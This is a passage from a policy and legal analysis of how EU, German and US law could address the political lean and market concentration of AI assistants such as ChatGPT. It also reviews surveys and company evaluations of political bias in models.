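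The other option was to call ChatGPT an online platform, meaning a service that "stores and disseminates information to the public" at a user's request. That definition fits a social network much better than a private conversation. The classification would also have helped OpenAI in court, because platforms have a safe harbour from liability for what their users post. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that its output is somebody else's material. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different for a tool built into a social network, as Grok is built into X.

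OpenAI must now assess the systemic risks of its service every year, take reasonable measures against them and pay for an independent audit. Under the law, these risks include harm to elections and civic debate, and to fundamental rights such as "the freedom and pluralism of the media". Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. This is the clearest duty on pluralism that European law places on the maker of an assistant.

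It is less clear what the assessment covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect it to examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers. That concerns source diversity, but an answer can lean differently from its sources. The law's wording does not exclude the lean of the answers themselves, but the Commission has not explained how a company should measure it. So far the Commission has issued three fines to very large platforms under this law, none of them about pluralism. Creatives Unite reports that they concerned unsafe or illegal goods on AliExpress and Temu and breaches of transparency rules by X.

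It's also uncertain whether the duties cover ordinary conversation. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. The law should apply when a user asks ChatGPT who the candidates are, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. The same could happen with the question of taxing the wealthy. If the system searches the web first, its answer is a search result, but if it answers from what the model learned in training, the law may not regulate the answer at all. Users often wouldn't notice the difference. It would be strange to leave out answers drawn from training, because a company's post-training choices influence them most.

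A company has to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's chat function could count as one. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. ChatGPT's designation doesn't seem to separate its functions, so the scope will probably remain unsettled until the Commission challenges a risk assessment or OpenAI challenges the Commission.

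### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the underlying model, so its rules apply whether or not an answer came from a web search. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

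People worry about a dominant assistant because of its reach, and a loss of pluralism would harm society as a whole. It is harder to show that a political lean is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model, because a small, cheap model can lean left or right as easily as a powerful one. Someone could reply that only a very capable model persuades people or attracts hundreds of millions of them. That argument is reasonable, but no court has tested it.

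The code of practice that accompanies these rules lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must always examine. That term fits a propaganda campaign better than an unplanned default stance. The Act also classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which covers a campaign's chatbot but not a general assistant. Under the Act's preamble, a risk assessment made under the Digital Services Act is presumed to be enough for a model that is part of a very large search engine, unless the assessment missed a significant risk. For ChatGPT, it remains uncertain how this applies to conversation.

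### Own content and the gap in German law

German lawyers have worked through the classification problem in more detail than anyone else. In June 2026 the country's media authorities published *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), a legal opinion they had commissioned from two law professors. The opinion concludes that an AI answer is normally the provider's own content, even when it summarises somebody else's article, because the summary doesn't exist in the original. A clearly marked quotation is an exception.

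German courts have mostly taken the same view. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google's autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content because its program had combined the words, but that Google had to check them only after a complaint. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich treated Google's AI summaries as the company's own statements and refused to apply the lenient 2013 rule.

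If the answers are the provider's own content, the Digital Services Act may not cover them, because it applies to intermediaries, which pass on information from others. Two months before the designation, Oster and Busch therefore thought that a decision by the Commission to apply the Act to AI search would be open to challenge. They also set out arguments for applying it. Legislators added search engines late in the negotiations without adjusting the rest of the text, and the EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. They would presumably have included AI search if they had known about it. Two related EU laws also define a search engine without requiring it to be an intermediary. I expect the EU's courts would find these arguments attractive, but OpenAI would have a respectable case.

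Germany's State Media Treaty, an agreement among the 16 federal states, raises the same problem in different terms. It sets rules for a "media intermediary", an online service that also "aggregates, selects and presents" journalistic content from others without combining it into a single product of its own. Search engines and social networks normally qualify if they have at least a million users a month in Germany. They must publish their main criteria for selecting and ranking content, and they may not systematically discriminate against journalistic content, for instance because of its politics.

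Oster and Busch distinguish an assistant's answer from its links. The answer is the company's own content, so the rules for intermediaries mostly don't apply to it. They do apply to how the company selects links for further reading, because those links lead to other people's content. A link that serves as the reference for a specific statement is part of the answer, like a footnote in an essay.

Oddly, this leaves the company with fewer duties concerning its assistant's text than a search engine has concerning a list of links, even though the company has more influence over the text. Suppose an assistant gives false information before a national election. The company is liable for its own content, but most false statements are legal, so liability achieves little. Journalists have a duty to check facts, but Oster and Busch think it doesn't apply here, because the law understands journalism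 to involve human editorial control. The duties of transparency and equal treatment apply to intermediaries, not to a company that provides its own content.

### Reform in Germany and at the Council of Europe

Oster and Busch recommend that the German states create a separate legal category for AI search engines. Providers would be responsible for their own content and would have to cite and link their sources, disclose how they select and rank them, treat journalistic publishers equally, and make particularly trustworthy publishers easy to find. These duties would help newspapers and let users trace where an answer came from, but they would do little about the answer's political lean.

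The states are amending their treaty now, but not in this way. The draft Ninth Amendment of 10 June 2026 does not comprehensively overhaul Germany's law on media concentration, although the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom reports that the amendment will. The draft removes the words "in television" from the heading of the section on protecting diversity of opinion in television, and adds a paragraph requiring KEK to run a public database of media owners (Senat von Berlin, *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge*, 2026). It keeps KEK's 30% threshold for television audiences and adds no new plurality test. The states' leaders plan to sign the amendment by January 2027, after informing their parliaments.

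The draft gives the media authorities a role under the AI Act, but only where media companies use AI for journalism or advertising. The authorities would supervise a regional newspaper that publishes AI-written match reports, but not the company whose assistant answers political questions from that newspaper's readers.

The Council of Europe's discussion is broader and at an earlier stage. Its committee of experts on media pluralism online has a mandate for 2026 and 2027 and is starting from the study by Brogi and Albanesi. Brogi and Albanesi think the central legal question is whether to treat online platforms mainly as private companies with their own right to free expression, as gatekeepers whose power brings duties of neutrality and transparency, or even as public utilities. Anything the committee proposes will probably take years to reach national law.

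Oster and Busch think that, under German and European law, AI companies can rely on freedom of communication for what their systems produce, so any restriction has to be proportionate. One aim that can justify a restriction is preventing one-sided power over public opinion. They also expect courts to protect an output more strongly the more it reflects a human decision. If they're right, a company that deliberately gave its assistant a political viewpoint would have a stronger claim to protection than one whose assistant picked up the same viewpoint by accident from its training data.

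## May US authorities regulate the viewpoints of AI assistants?

Preventing one-sided power over public opinion can justify restricting speech in Germany, but in the United States it usually can't justify a rule that changes what a private company publishes. American courts have been much more willing to accept limits on who may own the media. So whether a rule for AI assistants would survive in court depends mostly on what the government does about a company's influence, and only partly on how much influence the company has.

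### Why ownership limits and must-carry rules survived

In 1975 the FCC banned new combinations of a daily newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same community. Most existing combinations could continue, but in 16 small markets one owner had both the only daily newspaper and the only local radio or television station, and the FCC ordered those owners to give one up. Publishers objected that the FCC was penalising them for printing newspapers. In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rules. The rules applied regardless of an owner's opinions, and an owner who sold a station could still print anything.

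The FCC had little evidence that common ownership made a newspaper and a station more alike. The justices didn't require any, because they thought it unrealistic to expect two outlets with one owner to disagree as much as two rivals. The newspaper mergers that Ho and Quinn studied suggest that this prediction is only sometimes right. The Court also relied on the scarcity of frequencies, as in Red Lion, so the case doesn't establish that Congress may cap ownership of a medium that needs no licence.

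Cable television was such a medium, or close to one. A 1992 law required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and larger systems had to reserve up to a third of their channels for them. The companies compared this to the reply law in Tornillo. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that the companies had First Amendment rights and that cable had no shortage of frequencies. But a cable company controlled the wire into its subscribers' homes and could cut off any station it liked, whereas a newspaper can't stop its readers from buying another newspaper.

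The Court also considered the rule content-neutral, because it protected local stations regardless of what they broadcast. Four justices disagreed in 1994, arguing that Congress favoured broadcasters partly because it valued their local news, which would make the rule content-based and almost certainly unconstitutional. Judges review content-neutral rules under intermediate scrutiny. The government must have an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than that aim requires. Congress wanted to preserve free television for the roughly 40% of households without cable. In 1997, after a lower court had spent another 18 months gathering evidence, the Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. By then, about 94.5% of cable systems had complied without dropping any programming.

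### What Moody added

In 2021 Texas barred the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted how platforms treated political candidates and news organisations. Politicians in both states said Silicon Valley was silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws applied to. Five justices also explained why Texas would probably lose on the platforms' main feeds. They reasoned that a platform makes editorial choices when it decides which posts to show and how to rank them, and that a state may not "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression".

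The laws in Moody and Turner differ mostly in purpose. In Turner, Congress was protecting broadcasters from a competitor that could shut them out, and did not try to change the mix of opinions on cable. In Moody, Texas wanted to change the mix of opinions on Facebook. Many supporters of media pluralism want to do the same with AI assistants, so Moody hurts their case more than Turner helps it.

The justices did not decide, however, whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets it determine which posts those are.

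### Is an assistant's answer protected speech?

Those who think the First Amendment protects what an AI assistant says can point to the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that OpenAI makes editorial decisions in its Model Spec much as Facebook does in its rules on posts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, add that the Supreme Court has protected video games, even though what appears on the screen depends on the player. They also cite a 2014 case in which activists for democracy in China accused the search engine Baidu of hiding their work from American users on behalf of the Chinese government. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claim because ranking search results involves editorial judgement, even when an algorithm does it. If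 that reasoning protects even a search engine accused of censoring for a foreign government, it would presumably protect a company whose assistant leans left on taxes.

Users have their own First Amendment right to receive information, and the three groups point out that this right doesn't depend on who or what the source is. Even if nobody at OpenAI "says" what ChatGPT writes, a ban on certain answers would stop people from reading answers they wanted.

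The legal scholar Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that nobody at the company that develops a model knows what it will write in a given conversation, let alone intends to communicate it. Unlike a novelist, who chooses each sentence, a developer influences billions of answers that no employee will ever read. Salib's argument is strongest for answers the developer did not expect, and weaker for a default stance that the company has written down, trained the model to take and tested.

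Few courts have had to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled in a Florida lawsuit by a mother who blamed a Character.AI chatbot for her son's suicide. Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The ACLU cites two rulings the other way, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), in which judges protected political content made with AI. But those plaintiffs used AI to make parodies, which are easier to protect than an assistant's own answers to questions.

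### "Woke AI" and the government as a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump also named ideas he objected to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

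The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts and obtain basic documentation about the model and a way for staff to report answers that break the rules. They may ask for more, such as bias test results. The budget office did not set a political test for models to pass. A vendor can comply largely by being open about its system prompt and its evaluations, so the policy is milder than its title suggests.

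The order is probably lawful as applied to what the government buys. An agency may choose an assistant for its staff just as it chooses its own leaflets, and even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that this "may well be permissible". But the government can't use its money to control what a supplier says elsewhere. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required AIDS charities to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal funding. This limit may not protect users much in practice, because companies often sell the government and the public versions of the same model, and changing both may be cheaper than maintaining two sets of political defaults.

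### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

In July 2025, the month of Trump's order on "woke AI", Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey said these answers might deceive consumers, demanded internal documents about how the companies shaped such answers, and suggested that the companies could lose their legal immunity for content on their services. He wrote to Microsoft even though, according to the account he relied on, its Copilot had refused to rank anyone.

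A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and consumer law has never required opinions to be correct. Bailey would have had great difficulty winning in court, but a letter can pressure a company without a lawsuit. The Supreme Court recognised this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), where a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors notices that mentioned prosecution and frightened them into withdrawing the books. In 2024 the Court unanimously reaffirmed, in *NRA v. Vullo*, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But a company has to sue to benefit from that principle, and quietly adjusting an answer about Trump costs much less than suing.

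### The FTC's theory of hidden steering

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has since developed a more careful version of Bailey's argument. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws and told the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. In response, the FTC released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, with the approval of both its commissioners.

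For decades the FTC has treated a claim, omission or practice as deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to that consumer's decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes how the FTC applies this test to AI assistants. It quotes advertising, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and concludes that companies promise the best answer their technology can produce. Consumers believe this promise and rely on the answers. On this reasoning, a company deceives consumers if it secretly trains its model to put some other aim first.

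The FTC's deception theory covers only deliberate choices, so it doesn't apply when a model invents a court case because of its technical limits. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC is concerned about companies that change outputs to advance an ideology, to avoid liability under state law, or in response to political or public pressure. Including political pressure is awkward for the government, because the theory would then cover a company that changed its model's ranking of presidents after a letter from Missouri.

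A company that had hidden an aim from users could keep that aim by disclosing it. The FTC wants any disclosure to be prominent, and more so the further an assistant departs from what users expect. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and it is unclear whether a long public document like the Model Spec would be. The FTC also doesn't explain how to distinguish ordinary safety training from ideological steering.

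### The case for the proposal

The First Amendment does not protect misleading claims about a product. Few people would object if the FTC acted against a company that advertised an impartial assistant while taking money to recommend one brand of insurance. Users can't inspect a model's training, so a hidden political aim is no easier for them to detect than a hidden commercial one. They also ask assistants about medicine and money. The FTC cites a figure, taken from a *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research, that more than 90% of users don't check the answers further. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as more people get their information through them.

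Supporters can add that requiring disclosure is a much lighter demand than requiring balance. Gab could go on offering a conservative assistant, because it openly describes it as one. The principle doesn't favour conservatives, either. Grok's makers market it as "truth-seeking", and Musk had its answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation replaced overnight because he disliked it. This isn't a clean example, because he did it in public and the question has no factual answer. A similar change made secretly to a factual answer would fit the FTC's theory well.

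### Objections to the proposal

Critics doubt that consumers hold the belief the FTC attributes to them. Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC's own policy on deception requires outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand an implied claim, unless its meaning is obvious. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF found no survey, comprehension study or complaint data in the proposal. They also noticed that the advertisements the FTC quotes make different promises, including "unfiltered answers" from Grok and "safe" ones from Claude. This suggests that customers already know the products have different characters.

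There is also no neutral model to compare a steered one with, because post-training always reflects somebody's preferences. Accuracy is a sensible test of the date a model gives for a battle, but much less so of its whole way of answering. The tax question from the Model Spec has no accurate answer that a company could suppress.

The constitutional objection is the most serious. The three groups imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, which also promise the truth and have politics they don't always declare. The FTC faced this question in 2004, when two liberal groups asked it to act against Fox News for the slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, the Republican appointee Timothy Muris, declined because the FTC would have had to judge the news itself, which he thought the First Amendment left to the public. The same reasoning seems to apply to the word "accurate" on an assistant's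 website, unless courts decide that assistants' answers aren't speech.

The FTC's examples weakened its position. It warns of developers who correct "historical injustices" in the facts or pursue "so-called 'equity'", which are complaints from one side of American politics. The three groups call this viewpoint discrimination and say they would object equally if a later FTC used the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. The ACLU adds that mandatory disclosure would not solve the problem, because a company would have to describe its values in terms that satisfied a government agency.

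The line between steering and error also raises a constitutional problem, because under Moody the First Amendment protects deliberate choices about which views to present. The distinction makes sense in consumer law, which has long treated lies more harshly than mistakes. Here, though, the FTC would regulate the answers with the strongest claim to protection and leave alone the lean that a model picked up by accident from its training data.

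### Colorado and the power to displace state law

The proposal also aims to override conflicting state law. Colorado has a law against discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring, and the FTC argues that it may push companies to distort accurate outputs so that results look fairer. On this view, training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could itself break federal law, as Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. The FTC (2026) says that a state law is "impliedly preempted", or displaced, to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado's law would therefore give way wherever it required outputs that federal law forbids as deceptive.

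The logic is sound, but its premise is doubtful. The ACLU knows of no state law that requires a company to deceive anyone, and a company could presumably comply with Colorado's law and tell its customers so. Turning down a job applicant is also conduct, which governments may regulate, so rules about it don't censor "truthful" outputs. The National Consumer Law Center disputes that correcting bias reduces accuracy. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended more men because men applied for jobs more aggressively, not because of their qualifications. A policy statement also only announces how an agency reads the law, and judges decide for themselves whether a state law conflicts with federal law.

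In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against the original version of Colorado's law, and a court order stopped the state from enforcing it. In May the legislature passed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. The FTC thinks the new version "poses many of the same concerns". Both versions have much more to do with job applications than with how an assistant discusses taxes.

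### Where the proposals stand

Comments on the FTC's statement closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. According to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the agency issued a separate statement in August on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results. The proposal can still do harm as a draft, because companies now know what the agency dislikes and can't challenge a draft in court as easily as a fine.

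The FCC has done less. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) requires the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Carr promised to do so and said he was "open-minded" about the outcome, FedScoop reported. He has 90 days to start the proceeding once the Commerce Department publishes a list of objectionable state laws. That list was due on 11 March 2026 but had not appeared by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding since.

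This is separate from an earlier FCC inquiry, from September 2025, into whether rules on building broadband networks could be used against state AI laws. Twenty-four attorneys general opposed that idea, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) argued that Congress never gave the FCC any such power. A disclosure standard would face the same objection. Congress could remove the objection by passing a law, but Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

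### Which rules could survive in court

Ordinary competition law is the safest option legally. In 1945 the Supreme Court let the government use it against the Associated Press, a news agency whose members could keep their local rivals out, and rejected the argument that press freedom prevented this. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF recommend the same approach to concentration among AI companies. A special ownership cap for assistants would be less certain to survive, because the 1978 ruling relied heavily on broadcasters being licensed. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell or leave the country, but it relied on the danger to Americans' data and avoided the government's other argument, that China might manipulate what users see. Legislators who wanted a cap would be wise to justify it by competition and the number of independent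 sources, and to have evidence ready.

The FTC could also win a narrower case than the one it has proposed. If OpenAI broke its pledge about ChatGPT's system messages by secretly telling the model to favour one presidential candidate, the FTC could prove the breach from the message itself, without deciding which candidate deserved favour. Requirements to publish facts, such as the text of a system prompt, also have a reasonable chance of being upheld. The Supreme Court gives more leeway to compulsory disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", though judges disagree about how far that leeway extends. A compulsory statement of a company's own ideology is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

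Courts would be less likely to uphold a must-carry rule for assistants, such as a duty to link to news publishers regardless of their politics. Its defenders would need to show that an assistant controls access to the news as a cable company controlled which channels reached its subscribers, even though users can open a rival's app in seconds. They would also have to explain why adding links to an answer doesn't alter the company's own speech.

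A duty of balance is the least likely to survive. To uphold a fairness doctrine for assistants, the Supreme Court would have to hold that their answers aren't protected speech, or extend *Red Lion* to a medium that doesn't depend on scarce broadcast frequencies. Even then, a rule aimed only at "woke" answers might fail. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down a ban on certain racist and other bigoted insults because, even when a government may ban a whole category of speech, it may not ban only the viewpoints it dislikes within that category.

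## How concentrated are AI assistants, and how alike are their stances?

A rule on opinion power would have little to address unless a few assistants reached much of the public and gave similar answers to contested questions. There are plenty of figures on how many people use assistants, but fewer on how many ask them about politics. Researchers, companies and one regulator have tested assistants' answers, and their results sometimes contradict each other.

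### Assistants as a source of news

The best international figures on the use of AI chatbots for news come from the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets. One in ten had used one in the previous week, up from 7% a year earlier.

| Source of news | Share of respondents who use it |
|---|---|
| Social media and video networks | 54% |
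| Television | 52% |
| News organisations' websites and apps | 51% |
| Facebook | 43% |
| YouTube | 34% |
| TikTok | 20% |
| News podcasts | 11% |
| AI chatbots | 10% |

All chatbots together reach about as many people with news as podcasts do, and less than a quarter as many as Facebook alone. Many young people have never had a newspaper habit for chatbots to replace. Among 18- to 24-year-olds who hadn't read a newspaper in the past week, 56% had never read one regularly. Chatbot use for news doubled to 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece, but did not grow in the United States, France, Germany or Britain, which had the lowest figure, 4%. Of all respondents, 20% trusted chatbots' answers about the news, compared with 37% who trusted news in general.

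People who use chatbots for news also tend to follow a lot of other news. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", against 22% of all respondents. This lowers chatbots' attention share, as Prat measures it, because their users divide their attention among many sources. If a typical chatbot user divides their attention equally among five sources, all chatbots together have only 2% of the public's attention to news, too little for a regulator of media ownership to intervene.

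The survey probably understates their role, though. It covered standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, but not the AI summaries in Google's search results. It was also about news, and someone who asks whether the wealthy should pay more tax may not think of that as news. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall cites his own survey's estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics.

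General use is much larger. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) cites the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, who said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November and that its search-like queries numbered about 20% of Google's. OpenAI counts as search-like any request that people would once have taken to a search engine, including questions about health and money. The figures show how many people habitually ask ChatGPT questions, but not how often they ask about contested topics.

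### ChatGPT's share of users, visits and sessions

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share range from under half to more than four-fifths, depending on what is counted. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that its share of monthly users, as measured by the research firm Sensor Tower, fell below half this year. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compares the seven largest assistants using Similarweb's counts of website visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers website and app sessions combined across six services, and reports that ChatGPT had more than 81% of them and no rival reached 10%.

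| Unit | Month (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | about 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Website visits | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Website and app sessions | September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | about 0.67 | 1.5 |

Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but adds about 300 sessions a month to ChatGPT and one to Gemini. Sessions reflect attention better than user counts do, so the last row is probably the best guide to opinion power. The market is concentrated by all three measures. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.18.

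All three rows leave something out. Similarweb's visits don't include mobile apps, according to *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), and Google's count of a billion monthly Gemini users doesn't include the billion people who use "AI Mode" in its search engine. Momentic leaves out Meta's assistant and most Chinese ones. The smaller shares are especially uncertain. Sensor Tower put Grok below 5% in May, but Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026) gave it 15.2% of the app market. The discrepancy matters for pluralism because Grok is the large assistant whose owner has most openly changed its politics.

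The three largest assistants account for 89% of the time people spend in assistant apps, according to 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). ChatGPT's share of the traffic that chatbots send to other websites was still 77% in April after a year of decline, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026).

But the shares change faster than newspaper circulations or broadcast audiences usually do. 林 reports that in the year to October, Claude's share of website visits rose from 2.3% to 11.5% and Gemini's from 13.6% to 24.2%.

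### Several products on one company's model

Counting products can hide concentration when several of them run on one company's model. Microsoft's Copilot relies largely on OpenAI's models, and Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base a new version of Siri on Google's Gemini. If ten apps each have 10% of users, their HHI is 0.10, which looks like healthy competition. But if six run on one company's model and four on another's, the HHI by model is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, and the effective number falls from ten to about two.

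Counting models can also overstate concentration, since a business that builds on a model may change its default stance with a system prompt. It is hard to say in general how much of the original stance survives. Truth Search, which Truth Social built on technology from the AI company Perplexity, combines conservative sources with left-of-centre answers. This suggests that Truth Social chose the sources but the models Perplexity supplied kept their political lean. To measure concentration, a regulator would need to know how many answers each model produces across all the products that use it, and companies rarely publish that.

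### What American readers perceive

In 2025 Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of AI models' answers to 30 political questions. The answers came from 24 models from eight companies, and participants compared them in pairs without seeing the models' names. They made 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

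*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. This agreement between the parties is the most striking result, because it rules out the explanation that conservatives simply dislike any answer they disagree with. Participants rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with four times the slant of Google's. Their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

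One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Participants rated an answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. It supported abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. They rated a Google model's answer, which covered both sides and the disagreement among states, as neutral. They rated an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning, so an average slant can hide differences on a single issue.

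When the researchers told the models to be neutral, participants saw less slant and thought the answers were better. Hall reports that in a rerun in late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. People may rate unslanted answers higher in a survey and still choose an assistant that agrees with them.

The method measures perception, and people can perceive an accurate statement as partisan. Harrison reports that Hall himself warned that what users think is neutral may not be correct. All participants were American, so a "neutral" answer here means one that Americans in 2025 found neutral.

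### How Anthropic and OpenAI grade their own models

In late 2025, two companies published tests of their own models. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposite political sides. One request might ask for a persuasive essay on Republican health policy and the other for one on Democratic health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether a model had put equal depth, effort and evidence into both answers.

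| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude didn't rank first in Anthropic's evaluation, which is reassuring. But Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, and GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt, so the comparison with GPT-5 may favor Claude. As a check, the company had other models grade some of the pairs of answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas two human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

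Most of these requests ask for a viewpoint, so the test measures something close to steerability, meaning how faithfully an assistant adopts a viewpoint on request, more than its default stance. An assistant could score 97% and still favour one party when nobody tells it which side to take. The test also measures how often a model mentions the opposing view, which is closer to a default. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, but in only 46% of its answers.

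OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". One charged question asks why the government doesn't use the military against an "invasion" at the border. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
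- giving political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias, while strongly worded liberal questions produced more than strongly worded conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. The denominator includes answers on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and code. If 1% of answers were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. The estimate allows for up to 100,000 biased answers per billion. The test also leaves out answers that draw on web search. Its standard of objectivity comes from the Model Spec, so it can't detect a slant in the Model Spec itself.

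Hall calls both efforts serious but doesn't think companies should grade themselves. He and his colleagues found that models' judgements of slant often differ from those of Americans. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify news articles. The models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19% of far-left articles but only 2% of far-right ones. A model that makes these errors could misjudge any assistant it grades, including one from a rival company. Hall himself isn't fully independent, since he discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.

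### Why the tests disagree about Grok

Studies disagree about Grok's political leanings. Raters placed xAI's models second furthest left in the first study by Westwood and his colleagues, and Grok furthest left in the rerun. Anthropic's test found Grok 4 almost perfectly even-handed. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which has models write freely through several rounds of role play, found that seven of eight models leaned left and only Grok leaned right. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes the same conflict in the wider literature on Grok.

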